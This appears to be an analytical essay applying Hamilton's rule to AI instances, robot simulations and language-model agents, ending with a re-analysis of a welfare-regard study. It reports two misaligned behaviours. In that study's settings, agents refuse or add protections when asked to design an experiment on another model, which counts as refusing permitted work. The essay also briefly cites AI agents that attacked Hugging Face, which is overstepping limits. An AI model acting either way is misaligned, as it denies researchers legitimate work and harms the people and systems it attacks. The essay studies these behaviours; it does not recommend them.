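The model does not necessarily pursue the reward, either. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares the preferences of AI systems to hunger, which selection shaped in our ancestors because food mattered to survival. Hungry people want food for its own sake and eat without calculating fitness. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that the same behaviour in training can come from different motives, which can lead to radically different behaviour afterwards. It also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out how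 an AI's motives might change when the AI reflects on them.

That matters less for classification, since the grid sorts effects. But once training stops, an instance's acts no longer change the weights, so they have no effect on future behaviour unless developers later train on the record. A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asked what happens if a model keeps learning while people use it. Anyone adding up the effects would then have to say which period of use the total covers.

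### Three instances and one sacrifice

Suppose three instances of one model work on separate problems, and one has extra computing time. If it keeps the time, it solves its own problem and scores 1, while the other two fail and score 0. If it gives the time away, it scores 0 and the others score 1 each. Giving therefore lowers its own score by 1 and raises the others' combined score by 2. Since the instances are exact copies, Hamilton's rule with r = 1 would favour giving, as it does between clones.

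Whether training favours giving depends on how the developer assigns the rewards. A standard method, the *policy gradient*, changes the weights θ by

Δθ = α Σᵢ (Gᵢ − vᵢ) ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

Here aᵢ is the action that instance i took in situation sᵢ, and π is the probability that the weights gave to that action. ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. Gᵢ is the return credited to the instance, vᵢ is the average return in that situation, and α sets the size of the step. The update makes an action more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse.

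In a simple case, a single number θ controls the choice, and the instance gives the time away with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient term is then 1 − p after giving and −p after keeping. This example starts with p at 0.2 and omits α.

| | Individual returns | Summed returns |
|---|---|---|
| Return credited for giving | 0 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Return credited for keeping | 1 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
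| Average return, v | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Change in θ after giving | 0.8 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.64 | 0.8 × (2 − 1.2) = +0.64 |
| Change in θ after keeping | −0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = −0.04 | −0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = +0.04 |
| Average change in θ | −0.16 | +0.16 |

With individual returns the sacrifice becomes rarer, and with summed returns it becomes more common. If giving costs the actor c and brings each of two recipients b, the average changes are

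individual returns: −p(1 − p)c

summed returns: p(1 − p)(2b − c).

Training on summed returns therefore strengthens giving only when 2b is greater than c. If each recipient gained only 0.4, the total would fall from 1 to 0.8, and this training would weaken giving too.

In population genetics, when two variants of a gene compete, the frequency p of one changes by p(1 − p) times the difference in fitness, divided by the average fitness. The formula in this example also contains p(1 − p), but it gives the change in θ, and the resulting change in p is smaller by another factor of about p(1 − p). A behaviour the model shows once in a hundred attempts will therefore spread roughly a hundred times more slowly than it would if p itself changed by p(1 − p) times the difference in return. Rare sacrifices can take a long time to become common, even when the developer rewards the whole group.

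### Why identical weights are not enough

Instances do not necessarily favour each other just because they share every weight. The two recipients contribute to the update, but each contribution is the recipient's return multiplied by the gradient of its own actions. Suppose they used the extra time to finish a proof and a piece of code. Their rewards then make the model more likely to write such proofs and code, but not to give time away, because neither recipient did that.

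In reproduction, a gene for helping can spread through a relative who never helps. A helpful bird's nieces and nephews may carry the gene even though their mother never helped anyone. Instances that train on individual returns have no equivalent, so training discourages sacrifice as if r were 0, even though the instances have identical weights.

Summing the returns credits the recipients' gains to the action that caused them. A developer could also credit each instance with its own return plus a fraction m of the others'. The average change in θ is then p(1 − p)(2mb − c), and m takes the place of r in Hamilton's rule. In the example, giving spreads if m is more than one half. The value of m does not have to match how similar the agents are, although some experimenters have deliberately weighted rewards by similarity.

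Identical weights do act like r = 1 if selection works on whole sets of weights. Suppose a developer trains two models, one whose instances always give the time away and one whose instances always keep it, and retains whichever scores more per group. The giving model wins by 2 to 1, so the developer copies everything in it, including the tendency to give, just as clones pass on all their genes. Choosing a model for release can therefore favour the same sacrifice that training selects against.

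Training on individual returns can also make a model more self-sacrificing by accident. A large model uses many of the same weights for different actions, so an update that makes it better at using help may also make it offer help more or less readily, and it is hard to predict which.

Training on individual returns can even favour an agreement to make sacrifices. Suppose the three instances are equally likely to have the spare time and don't yet know which of them will. If all three agree, they can adopt a binding rule that whoever has it must give it away. Each instance's expected score is 2/3 with the rule and 1/3 without it. Agreeing raises each instance's own expected return, so training can reinforce it, and the agreement is mutual benefit. If the rule is not binding, the instance with the spare time still does better by keeping it, and training on individual returns will weaken compliance.

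With summed returns, an observer who wants to stay close to Hamilton should still classify the sacrifice as altruism, because the giver's own score falls. The return that the algorithm credits to the giver rises from 1 to 2, but that total includes what the others received, much as inclusive fitness includes effects on relatives. The summed return explains why the act persists. This classification only works if each instance has its own score. If the grader marks a single joint answer, there is no individual loss to count.

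Summed returns also make credit less accurate. An instance that did nothing useful gets the same return as the one that made the sacrifice, so the algorithm strengthens whatever the idle instance happened to be doing. These errors average out over many attempts, since idleness coincides with high totals no more often than chance would suggest, but the return from a single run does not show what each instance contributed. One remedy is to credit each instance with the group's total minus an estimate of what the total would have been had that instance acted differently. Biologists use the same counterfactual method for b and c.

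### Completed tasks

Completed tasks are easier to observe than copies and do not depend on any training method. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose them for robots. They replace fitness with productivity, meaning the rate at which an agent completes its task or reaches its goal, and replace relatedness with the relative importance of the agents' tasks:

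rᵢⱼ = wⱼ/wᵢ,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the importance of the tasks of agents i and j. An agent accepts a cost when r times the benefit to the other is at least as large.

In the simplest example, two robots have to swap places, and each tends to move away from the other when they come close. If both head straight for their goals, they get stuck. Under the altruism condition, both give way and pass if their tasks are equally important. If the blue robot's task matters less than the red one's, the blue robot reverses away from its goal until they can get around each other, and takes the longer detour.

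This r can be greater than 1, which relatedness normally cannot. If the other robot's task is four times as important, r is 4, and the first robot should give up as much as four units of its own progress for one unit of the other's. For the other robot, r is then 1/4, whereas siblings are equally related to each other. Importance is always positive here, so spite can never satisfy the rule.

Choosing units for a substitute for fitness is harder. Butler and Egerstedt measure an agent's productivity by multiplying its velocity towards its goal by the remaining distance. A robot that moves straight ahead at one metre per second scores 10 when it is ten metres away and 1 when it is one metre away, so the same detour reduces productivity more at the start of the journey. They acknowledge that their first formulas for cost and benefit have different units, because the benefit describes a change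 in the other agent's rate of progress, and they revise them later in the paper. Counting the tasks a language model completes raises a similar difficulty, because fixing a typing error and proving a theorem would each count as one task.

Completed tasks are easy to credit to individual agents if each has its own assignment, and an instance can have a total for as long as it runs. But counting them does badly on feedback, because a robot that completes more tasks does not make its way of acting more common. The designers wrote the altruism condition into the controller, so Hamilton's rule here is an instruction they chose rather than a prediction about what will spread.

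An unfinished task is also not obviously a loss to the agent. If an instance abandons a customer's work to help another instance with somebody else's, the customer bears the loss. Calling this a sacrifice by the instance treats the assignment as the instance's own interest. That may be convenient shorthand, but an analysis that uses it should say so.

### Welfare and preferences

If an AI system can fare well or badly, its welfare would be a more natural substitute for fitness than tasks, because the system itself would bear the losses. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) distinguishes two accounts of welfare. Experientialist theories hold that it consists of good and bad experiences, and desire theories that it consists of satisfied and frustrated preferences. According to the paper, whether models have welfare on either account is uncertain and contested.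 It cites both researchers who think language models could be sentient and others who think consciousness probably requires a living organism.

They study something easier to observe, which they call welfare regard. This is a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others that may have welfare, for their own sake. They describe it as a form of altruism, but they define it by motive, regardless of what the actor loses by the act. In one of their tests, an agent can cancel its own computing jobs so that another agent's jobs can run. The researchers can count the jobs, but they can't tell whether either agent is better or worse off, and they say that they measure only apparent regard.

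Suppose that each of the three instances in the earlier example wants as many problems solved as possible. The instance that gives its time away gets two problems solved instead of one, which better satisfies its preference, so the act is mutual benefit. If it wants only its own problem solved, the same act is altruism. An observer would need to know what the system prefers before assigning the first sign, and may not be able to infer this from its behaviour alone. The experience account avoids this difficulty but requires knowing what giving the time away feels like, if it feels like anything.

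Boudry's objection is more basic. He thinks current systems have no "locus of interest", and quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's description of systems that start dozens of models on demand, with "no persistent, unified entity". This is a good reason to doubt that such a system has a lifetime total of welfare, but a weaker reason to deny that it has any welfare, because Boudry ties interests to replication and neither theory of welfare does. For example, if a sterile worker bee feels pain, that pain is bad for her whatever happens to her genes.

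An AI system's welfare also need not affect which of its behaviours spread. In animals, welfare and fitness tend to go together because pain usually accompanies damage that lowers fitness. But a developer could reward a model for behaviour that frustrated the model's preferences, if it had any, and the behaviour would spread.

### Payoffs in a stated game

The most cautious proposal is that nothing in AI systems replaces fitness, and that an observer can classify only the payoffs of a game whose rules are written down. Drexler's view of machine learning supports this, since he writes that selection there operates on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". If so, an AI instance has nothing that corresponds to reproductive success.

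Acts can still be classified clearly in a game with stated rules. In the example with three instances, the giver's score falls by 1 and each recipient's rises by 1, so the act is −/+. The rules fix which player receives each payoff and when the game ends, so an observer can total each player's payoffs and label the act without knowing how the model was trained or whether it feels anything.

However, the label depends on the scoring rules. If the designer adds a bonus equal to half of what the other players score, the giver gets 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as if it had kept the time, so the act falls outside the strict definitions. With a larger bonus, the same act becomes mutual benefit. A designer can't revise an animal's fitness in this way, although an observer still has to choose the baseline and the recipients.

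The classification also doesn't explain behaviour by itself. An animal's act that lowers its own fitness suggests relatedness as the explanation, but a model's act that lowers its own payoff in a game does not. The model may have learned the behaviour under a different scoring rule or from human writing in its training data, or the user may have asked for it. Stated payoffs seem the best measure for classifying acts, because they are the only one that another observer can check. Reinforcement is closer to fitness as an explanation of why a model acts that way. Biologists can use fitness for both purposes, but studying AI systems usually requires a separate measure for each.

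### Instance, weights or family

Finding a counterpart to fitness in AI systems is difficult partly because the cost and the feedback fall on different things. The instance loses the score, but it ends with its task, and any learning from the loss happens only if the algorithm changes the weights, which lose no score themselves. In an animal, the body that bears the cost also carries the genes that selection acts on.

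Changing the actor therefore changes the label for the same gift of computing time.

| Actor | Who else is affected | Effect | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instance that gives | Two other instances | −1 for the actor, +1 for each of the others | Altruism |
| The shared weights | Nobody | The total rises from 1 to 2 | Not a social act |
| The shared weights, in competition with a rival model for customers | The rival model | More use for the actor, less for the rival | Selfishness |

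If the weights are the actor, the three instances are parts of one individual, and the sacrifice is like a skin cell dying to protect the body. The act is then social only if it affects another model.

Cassel and colleagues suggest that the agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 may similarly have treated the whole swarm as their "self". They also found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models of their own family than for others, while Grok 4.3 showed less. Such findings could help explain why a model helps, but they do not determine who the actor is, just as an ant's ability to recognise nestmates does not make the colony the actor.

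Whether an act counts as altruism can depend on whether the actor is a single model or its whole family. Suppose that a model writes training data for its successor, and the developer withdraws the older model sooner as a result. If the actor is the older model's weights and fitness is measured by continued use, this is altruism towards the successor. If the actor is the family, one part of it has replaced another and there is no recipient. Applying Hamilton's rule to the first case would also require a value for the relatedness between the two models. That value may be hard to determine, because their weights may have no simple correspondence, particularly if the developer changed the architecture, and the successor may have learned much of its behaviour from other sources.

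## Simulated agents and robots with known costs and benefits

In a simulation, the experimenter decides what each act costs and whom it benefits, which removes most of the guesswork involved in studying wasps and turkeys. Some researchers let simulated agents reproduce and watch which behaviours spread. Others reward each agent partly for what other agents gain and watch what the agents learn. Agents come to help each other in both kinds of study, but in the first because helping spreads through reproduction and in the second because it is rewarded. This difference affects whether the help counts as altruism.

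### Robots that could keep or share their food

Waibel, Floreano and Keller simulated small wheeled robots that pushed food items to a white wall (*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, 2011). A neural network with 33 connections steered each robot, and a gene set the strength of each connection. One of the network's outputs determined whether the robot kept or shared each item it delivered. Keeping an item earned the robot c points, while sharing it earned the robot nothing and split b points equally among the other seven robots in its group. Sharing is therefore altruism compared with keeping the item.

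Each population had 200 groups of eight robots. A robot earned points from items it kept and from items its groupmates shared, and its chance of passing on its genome was proportional to its points. Waibel and colleagues set relatedness by filling the groups with clones. In a group with three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third, a groupmate is a clone a quarter of the time on average, so r is 0.25. Other mixtures gave values of about 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and groups assembled at random gave 0. They combined these five values with five ratios of c to b, and ran 20 populations of each combination for 500 generations.

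Sharing became common wherever r was greater than c/b and nearly disappeared wherever r was smaller. If c is 1 and b is 7, each groupmate gets one point from a shared item. In the group with sets of three, three and two clones, the sharer's clones receive an average of 1.75 points, more than the one point the sharer gives up. In groups of unrelated robots, sharing stayed rare even when c was a hundredth of b. When r equalled c/b, the proportion of items shared stayed near its starting value of one half on average but varied widely between populations, as expected if only chance was changing it.

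c and b did not depend on what the other robots did, so the experiment had no synergy, which causes much of the trouble in calculating costs and benefits. The rule could still have failed, because its derivations usually assume that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently. Here a single medium-sized mutation changed a robot's foraging performance by more than 25% in at least 40% of the cases tested, and in nearly 60% of cases its effect depended on another gene. The experiment therefore supports Hamilton's rule under strong selection with interacting genes, but it did not test the rule with synergy.

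Waibel and colleagues call a robot's total points its inclusive fitness, but Hamilton used the term differently, since their total includes help the robot received and leaves out help it gave. This does not affect the label, because the label depends only on the c points the sharer gives up.

An earlier experiment with similar robots is harder to classify. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes groups of ten robots with small tokens that one robot could push and large tokens that needed at least two. A small token earned a point for the robot that pushed it, and a large one earned a point for every robot in the group. Unrelated robots evolved to push small tokens, while related ones pushed large tokens "at the expense of their own individual fitness", according to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*. But the robots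 that push a large token also get a point each, so pushing it is mutual benefit compared with doing nothing. It is altruism only if the robot could have earned more from small tokens in the same time.

*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar contrast between relatives and strangers in simulated pairs of robots. Robots paired with their own clones evolved to help often in all ten runs. Those paired with unrelated partners helped less often than they would have by chance, which means they avoided helping.

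### Parents that feed their young

In all these experiments the designers awarded points. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) removed the score in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*. Up to 2,500 agents lived on a grid of 100 by 100 squares where plants grew at random. An agent used up energy by living and acting, gained 20 units from a plant, and died when its energy ran out. An agent with at least 85 units could use 30 of them to produce one offspring if the population was below its maximum. The offspring inherited its parent's neural network with small random changes. An agent could also give 20 units to the agent in front of it.

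Agents younger than 100 time steps were infants and could not reproduce. The researchers made infancy harder by reducing the energy infants got from food, making their attempts to eat fail more often, or making their attempts to move fail more often. They ran 20 simulations of 500,000 steps at each setting. Where being fed appeared to help infants more, agents fed others more often. They also directed more of the feeding at their own offspring than if they had fed whichever agent they happened to face.

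Taylor-Davies and colleagues estimated the benefit of feeding by comparing the lifespans of agents that had been fed as infants with those of agents that had not. This probably overstates the benefit, because an infant that lives longer has more time to be fed. The fed group would therefore live longer even if feeding did nothing, and the gap would be wider where many infants die early. The stronger evidence is that feeding changed in response to the conditions the researchers set themselves.

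They then tested how help reached relatives. In one set of runs, agents could no longer see which infants were their own, and in another, newborns appeared at random places on the grid. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit of feeding and the amount of feeding, and scattering the newborns weakened it more. So feeding depended mainly on parents and offspring being neighbours, as Hamilton expected for animals that settle close to their birthplace.

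Taylor-Davies and colleagues call the feeding altruistic, since the parent loses energy it could have used to survive or breed. Whether feeding lowers the parent's fitness depends on whether offspring are counted at birth or after infancy. Suppose a parent has 180 units of energy. It can produce six offspring and feed none of them, or produce two and feed each three times. If one in five unfed infants survives and four in five fed ones do, the parent has 1.2 surviving offspring on average without feeding and 1.6 with it. Feeding therefore gives the parent four fewer births but 0.4 more survivors.

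Fitness in Hamilton's scheme means surviving offspring, so feeding in this example is mutual benefit. In the simulation, parental care evolves without any designer rewarding it, but it is altruism only if parents feed their young beyond the point that maximizes their own number of surviving offspring. Feeding a sibling's young would be a better test of altruism.

### Language models with assigned morals

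In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) used language models to control agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type, and lasted up to 80 steps. *Universal* agents had written instructions to care about everyone and never to rob or fight. *Reciprocal* agents cared about those who cared in return, *kin-focused* agents only about their families, and *selfish* agents only about themselves. Offspring inherited their parent's type without mutation.

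Agents needed health points to survive. They gained points by gathering plants and hunting, and lost 10 when they produced a child. They could also give points away, rob each other or fight. These rules are explicit enough that each act can be classified. In the main setting, all agents had the same physical ability, so an attempt to rob or fight succeeded 60% of the time. The average effects in health points were as follows.

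| Act | Actor | Other agent | Label in health points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 3 points | −3 | +3 | Altruism |
| Try to rob 3 points, at a cost of 1 | +0.8 | −1.8 | Selfishness |
| Fight, at a cost of 1 | −1 | −3.6 | Spite |

However, health points are not the same as offspring. An attack that kills a rival can leave more food for the attacker and its children, which would make the attack selfish over a lifetime. When food was scarce, selfish agents attacked each other as competitors, and kin-focused agents attacked selfish ones. Hunting is also difficult to label. The agent that kills the animal receives all the points, so an agent that only wounds it loses health points and gains none unless the killer shares. In the hunts that Zhou and colleagues examined, killers mostly did not share in proportion to the others' contributions.

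The main result is the number of runs in which each type still had living members at the end. More than one type could survive a run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

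Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation is the main driver of survival and that selection works strongly against selfish agents in every setting. The survival counts only weakly support this. With plentiful food, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones. The researchers also argue that universal agents do best when judging others is costly, but in the setting they cite, which allowed less time to communicate, reciprocal agents survived more often. With two founders per type, a few early deaths can eliminate a type. Even the largest contrast for kin-focused agents, six of eight runs against none of four, would arise by chance about 6% of the time by Fisher's exact test. The evidence for kin-focused agents is somewhat stronger because they were also the most frequent survivors with plentiful food when the researchers ran the simulation on two other language models.

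The selfish agents are also instructed to have as many children as possible and make no effort to raise them, and a newborn has only 3 health points. In Hamilton's terms, a selfish animal would feed its own young, because they count towards its direct fitness. Some of these agents' failure may therefore come from neglecting their children rather than exploiting their neighbours.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that individual agents were following instructions. The instructions did not specify which type would last. No new types could arise, so selection could only act on four dispositions that people had written. The study also does not test Hamilton's rule, because nobody measured how many descendants an agent lost by giving and how many the recipient gained, although the simulation's family records might make that possible.

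### Relatedness written into the reward

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, studied agents that learn but do not reproduce. Each agent has a "genotype", a string of numbers that affects it only through its reward. The similarity h of two agents is the proportion of positions at which their strings match. The strings 1111 and 1110 match in three places out of four, so h is 3/4. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus the payoffs of the others, weighted by similarity:

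r*ᵢ = Pᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼPⱼ,

where the sum covers every other agent j. Pᵢ is the agent's *base payoff* and r*ᵢ its *modified reward*.

The agents play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Cooperating costs the player c and gives its partner b, and defecting does neither. The results below are for b = 3, c = 1 and h = 3/4.

| | Agent's base payoff | Partner's base payoff | Agent's modified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
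| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Only the agent cooperates | −1 | 3 | −1 + 2.25 = 1.25 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 3 | −1 | 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever its partner does, the agent gets a base payoff 1 higher by defecting than by cooperating, but a modified reward 1.25 higher by cooperating. In general, cooperating changes the modified reward by hb − c, so it raises that reward when hb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with h in place of r.

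In the first experiment, each of 64 agents had a different one of the 64 possible strings of six positions with two variants each. Every agent played every other. Each agent kept a separate estimate of the reward from each action against each opponent, and increasingly chose the action with the higher estimate. Agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was greater than c/b. When the researchers removed the weighted payoffs, all the agents defected.

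The agreement with Hamilton's rule confirms that the agents learned the behaviour their rewards favoured. It is weaker evidence about evolution than the robots' sharing, because Waibel and colleagues did not program the robots to value their relatives. Sharing spread because the clones that received food carried copies of the sharing gene. Rosseau's agents do not pass anything on, and the designer could just as easily have given strangers a weight of 0.9.

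The similarity h also differs from relatedness because its zero point is not the population average. Among the 64 agents, average similarity is 1/2, so Hamilton's 1970 measure gives R = (h − 1/2)/(1 − 1/2) = 2h − 1. Suppose c/b is 0.4. Under the designers' reward, an agent cooperates with every partner that matches it in at least three of the six positions, which is 42 of the 64 strings, counting its own. With R in place of h, it would cooperate only with those that match in at least five, which is 7 of the 64. Because h is never negative, the designers' reward can never favour spite, which means paying a cost to harm another agent.

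In a second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, so each used one strategy against all of them. The 64 agents formed eight communities of eight, and agents in the same community had the same genotype. The researchers varied the number of connections between communities. Cooperation was more common when most connections were within communities. If links between communities are a tenth as likely as links within them, agents' average similarity to their partners is about 0.75, so cooperating is worthwhile when b/c is above roughly 1.3. If both kinds of link are equally likely, the average falls to about 0.49 and b/c has to exceed 2. Some cooperation also appeared without the modified reward, but less.

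### Altruism by base payoff, mutual benefit by modified reward

Whether the cooperation in these games is altruism depends on which of the two quantities an observer counts.

| Currency | Effect on the agent that cooperates | Effect on its partner | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base payoff | −c = −1 | +b = +3 | Altruism |
| Modified reward | hb − c = +1.25 | b − hc = +2.25 | Mutual benefit |

The partner's modified reward rises by less than 3 because it includes three quarters of the agent's loss. Whenever cooperating raises the agent's modified reward, it also raises the partner's, since h is at most 1.

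Base payoff seems the better basis for labelling an act. Training strengthens whatever raises the modified reward, so by that measure a fully trained agent's act benefits the actor almost by definition. No self-sacrifice by a trained agent could then count as altruism, and the label would be uninformative. The modified reward explains why the act persists, as the summed return did for the instance that gave away its computing time.

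The modified reward resembles inclusive fitness but is not the same. When both agents cooperate, each agent's modified reward is 3.5, which includes the 3 points it received from its partner. Hamilton's calculation would count only the effects of the agent's own action, the 1 point it gave up and three quarters of the 3 points its partner gained, or −1 + ¾ × 3 = 1.25. The discrepancy does no harm here, because learning depends on the difference between the rewards for cooperating and defecting, which is 1.25 under either calculation.

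A harder objection is that the base payoff may not meaningfully belong to the agent. Training uses only the modified reward, so nothing in the agent responds to the base payoff separately. If another designer wrote the modified rewards of 3.5, 1.25, 2.25 and 0 directly into the rules of an ordinary game, agents would learn the same behaviour, and an observer would see mutual benefit with no sacrifice. The division between the agent's own payoff and its partner's exists only in the designer's equation. The label altruism is therefore more convincing when the base payoff is something the agent needs to continue, such as energy, than when it is only a term in the reward formula.

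Rosseau and colleagues plan to move their agents into a game world where they can gather food, fight and reproduce. One reward they propose gives an agent a point for every time step in which at least one copy of its genotype is alive, plus a weighted point for each related genotype. The reward has no separate term for the agent's own survival, so an agent with a living copy elsewhere could die without reducing the total. To decide whether its death was a sacrifice, an observer would have to record its survival or offspring separately from the reward.

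### Robots that give way

Butler and Egerstedt do not change each robot's own objective, but use Hamilton's rule, with task importance in place of relatedness, to limit its movements. Because each robot's progress remains a separate quantity, we can classify its acts without separating the parts of a combined reward. A robot that reverses for a robot with a more important task loses progress while the other gains it, so the act is altruistic when measured by progress.

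What they prove concerns the group. Robot 1 accepts a cost C₁ only if C₁ ≤ (w₂/w₁)B₂, where B₂ is the benefit to robot 2 and the w's are the importance of the two tasks. Multiplying by w₁ gives w₁C₁ ≤ w₂B₂. Robot 2's condition gives w₂C₂ ≤ w₁B₁ in the same way. Adding the two shows that

w₁(B₁ − C₁) + w₂(B₂ − C₂) ≥ 0,

so the weighted total of gains and losses is never negative. Butler and Egerstedt prove a version of this for any number of robots, provided that whenever one robot affects another, the other also affects it.

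The guarantee can hold while most of the robots do badly. In a simulation with eight robots, the researchers gave one task an importance of 1,000,000, another 1,000 and the other six 1 each. The less important robots changed course to avoid hindering the most important one, and some moved away from their own goals. The weighted total still satisfied the theorem, but almost all of it came from one robot's progress.

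These labels also depend on a very short time span, since the condition compares costs and benefits at each instant. When two equally important robots swap places, each slows its own progress at that moment to help the other. But neither would arrive if both held their course, so over the whole journey their joint behaviour is mutual benefit. One robot's act alone is harder to classify. If the other would have moved aside anyway, the robot might have arrived sooner by holding its course, and giving way would be a real sacrifice. Butler and Egerstedt suggest that future controllers should plan ahead instead of responding to instantaneous effects, which would bring the tally of costs and benefits closer to the lifetime total that biologists use.

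## Sorting the acts of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can run commands, spend money or send messages. A researcher studying one can come closer than a field biologist to watching the same individual both help and hold back in the same situation. She can save the agent's files, its messages and the state of the machines it uses just before it acts, then run the situation forward many times with the act and many times without it. Comparing the runs shows what the agent loses by acting and what the act achieves, but not how often agents choose to help.

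### A procedure in five steps

1. Name the actor and everyone the act could affect. The actor is usually one instance of a model. The others may include a second agent, the people who assigned the work and anyone waiting for the same machine.
2. Choose a currency that a log can record, such as finished jobs, and a time span long enough to include a returned favour.
3. Write down the baseline, the exact thing the actor does instead. "Keeps all its slots" is clear enough to run, but "does not help" could mean several things.
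4. Run both actions many times from the same saved starting point. The researcher imposes the action and lets everything after it run freely. If the agent chose for itself, it might give mostly when it had little to lose, and the two sets of runs would differ in other ways too.
5. For each party, subtract the average under the baseline from the average under the act, and calculate how far chance could have moved the difference. If the plausible range includes zero, leave the sign open.

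Suppose two agents share a computing queue. (The numbers here are invented.) The actor has eight jobs in the queue, and the other agent has six waiting behind them. In 50 runs in which the actor keeps its slots, it finishes 7.5 jobs on average and the other agent finishes 0.5. In 50 runs in which it gives the other agent two of its slots, it finishes 5.5 and the other agent 4.5. Giving up the slots therefore means that, on average, the actor finishes two fewer jobs and the other agent finishes four more.

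If single runs vary with a standard deviation of one job, each difference has a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. The 95% ranges are then about −2.4 to −1.6 for the actor and +3.6 to +4.4 for the other agent. The actor clearly loses and the other agent clearly gains, so the act is altruism. If the actor's measured loss were only 0.3 jobs, the range would be −0.7 to +0.1, and the researcher would need about 90 runs of each action to tell altruism from mutual benefit.

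The label also depends on the actor's circumstances and on the currency.

| What changes | Actor | Other agent | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 jobs | +4 jobs | Altruism |
| The actor has spare time and reruns both jobs later | 0 | +4 jobs | None under the 2007 definitions, altruism for Foster |
| The currency is the total finished for an operator who owns both agents | +2 jobs | +2 jobs | Mutual benefit |
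| As in the row above, but the actor's jobs are worth $100 each and the other agent's $20 | −$120 | −$120 | Spite |

With spare time, the actor finishes 7.5 jobs whether or not it gives. A researcher who stopped counting before the reruns finished would still record a loss of two jobs.

When both agents share one currency, as in the last row, the effects on them always have the same sign. No act can then be classed as altruism or selfishness, and a generous but wasteful gift is classed as spite. It seems better to keep a separate count for each agent and list the operator as a third party. The gift is then altruism between the agents, and it costs their operator $120.

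### Where the welfare-regard study counted costs and benefits

Cassel and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in seven settings. In each setting, one agent could do something for another that had no claim on its help. They counted behaviour consistent with concern for the other agent's welfare and averaged nine measures across the settings. Opus 4.8 scored 38%, and the other four scored between 27% and 32%.

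To place any of this behaviour in Hamilton's grid, we need to know what the helper lost and what the recipient gained. Both are much clearer in some settings than in others.

| Setting | Form of help | Loss to the helper | Gain to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing queue | Cancels some of its own six jobs | Counted from the scheduler's records | Room to run short jobs |
| Software-test capacity | Transfers capacity to the other agent | Counted in its own test batches | Fixed by the design: a quarter of the pool clears the other's whole backlog |
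| Purchasing | Transfers $1,987 | Fixed by the design: at least one of its six items | Fixed by the design: enough for all eight items |
| Managing a subagent | Comforts it after a review bot insults it | Not counted | Assumed |
| Chat with a struggling peer | Comforts it or offers to help | Time, not counted | Assumed |
| Designing an experiment on a model | Adds protections or refuses | Not counted | Assumed |
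| Monitoring a conversation | Intervenes against abuse | Stated in the prompt | Assumed |

The queue is the most careful of these. The helper holds every slot and has six jobs of about 18 minutes each, with about a minute to spare before a fixed cutoff. An agent that keeps its slots finishes all six, so the baseline is known in advance. Cassel and colleagues counted the jobs given up because a yes-or-no measure would have included gestures that lost the helper nothing. One agent released two jobs and still finished all six, like the spare-time case in the invented example. On average, helpers gave up 22% of their jobs, or 1.3 out of six.

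In the test-capacity and purchasing settings, the recipient has nothing to give back, so the helper can't expect repayment from it within the session. If costs and benefits are counted in finished work, giving is altruism in all three resource settings. The models' scores in those three settings look quite different from the overall ranking.

| Model | Share of its jobs given up in the queue | Sessions in which it gave test capacity | Sessions in which it gave purchasing funds | Average |
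|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19% | 36% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 95% | 3% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 86% | 8% | 37% |
| Grok 4.3 | 34% | 88% | 19% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 18% | 98% | 4% | 40% |

Opus 4.8 ranks first overall but last here, and Grok, second lowest overall, ranks first. Much of Opus's overall lead comes from settings in which nobody measured a loss. For example, it comforted the insulted subagent in 69% of episodes, compared with 1% for Grok. The table's averages and the 38% figure are both rough because they mix shares of jobs with shares of sessions. Opus also ran with a high reasoning setting in the capacity and purchasing tests, which may have lowered its rate of giving.

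GPT-5.5 gave in 95% of sessions in one setting and 3% in another, although both gifts cost the helper little and helped the recipient a lot. The instructions may explain some of the gap. In the capacity setting, the agent was instructed to do what the situation called for, and in the purchasing setting, to complete its assigned purchases. Opus 4.8 almost always gave in the capacity setting when the researchers described it as responsible for all the agents' outcomes, and almost never when they told it that its aim was its own backlog. The grid classifies acts of giving, and whether a model gives can depend on a sentence in its prompt.

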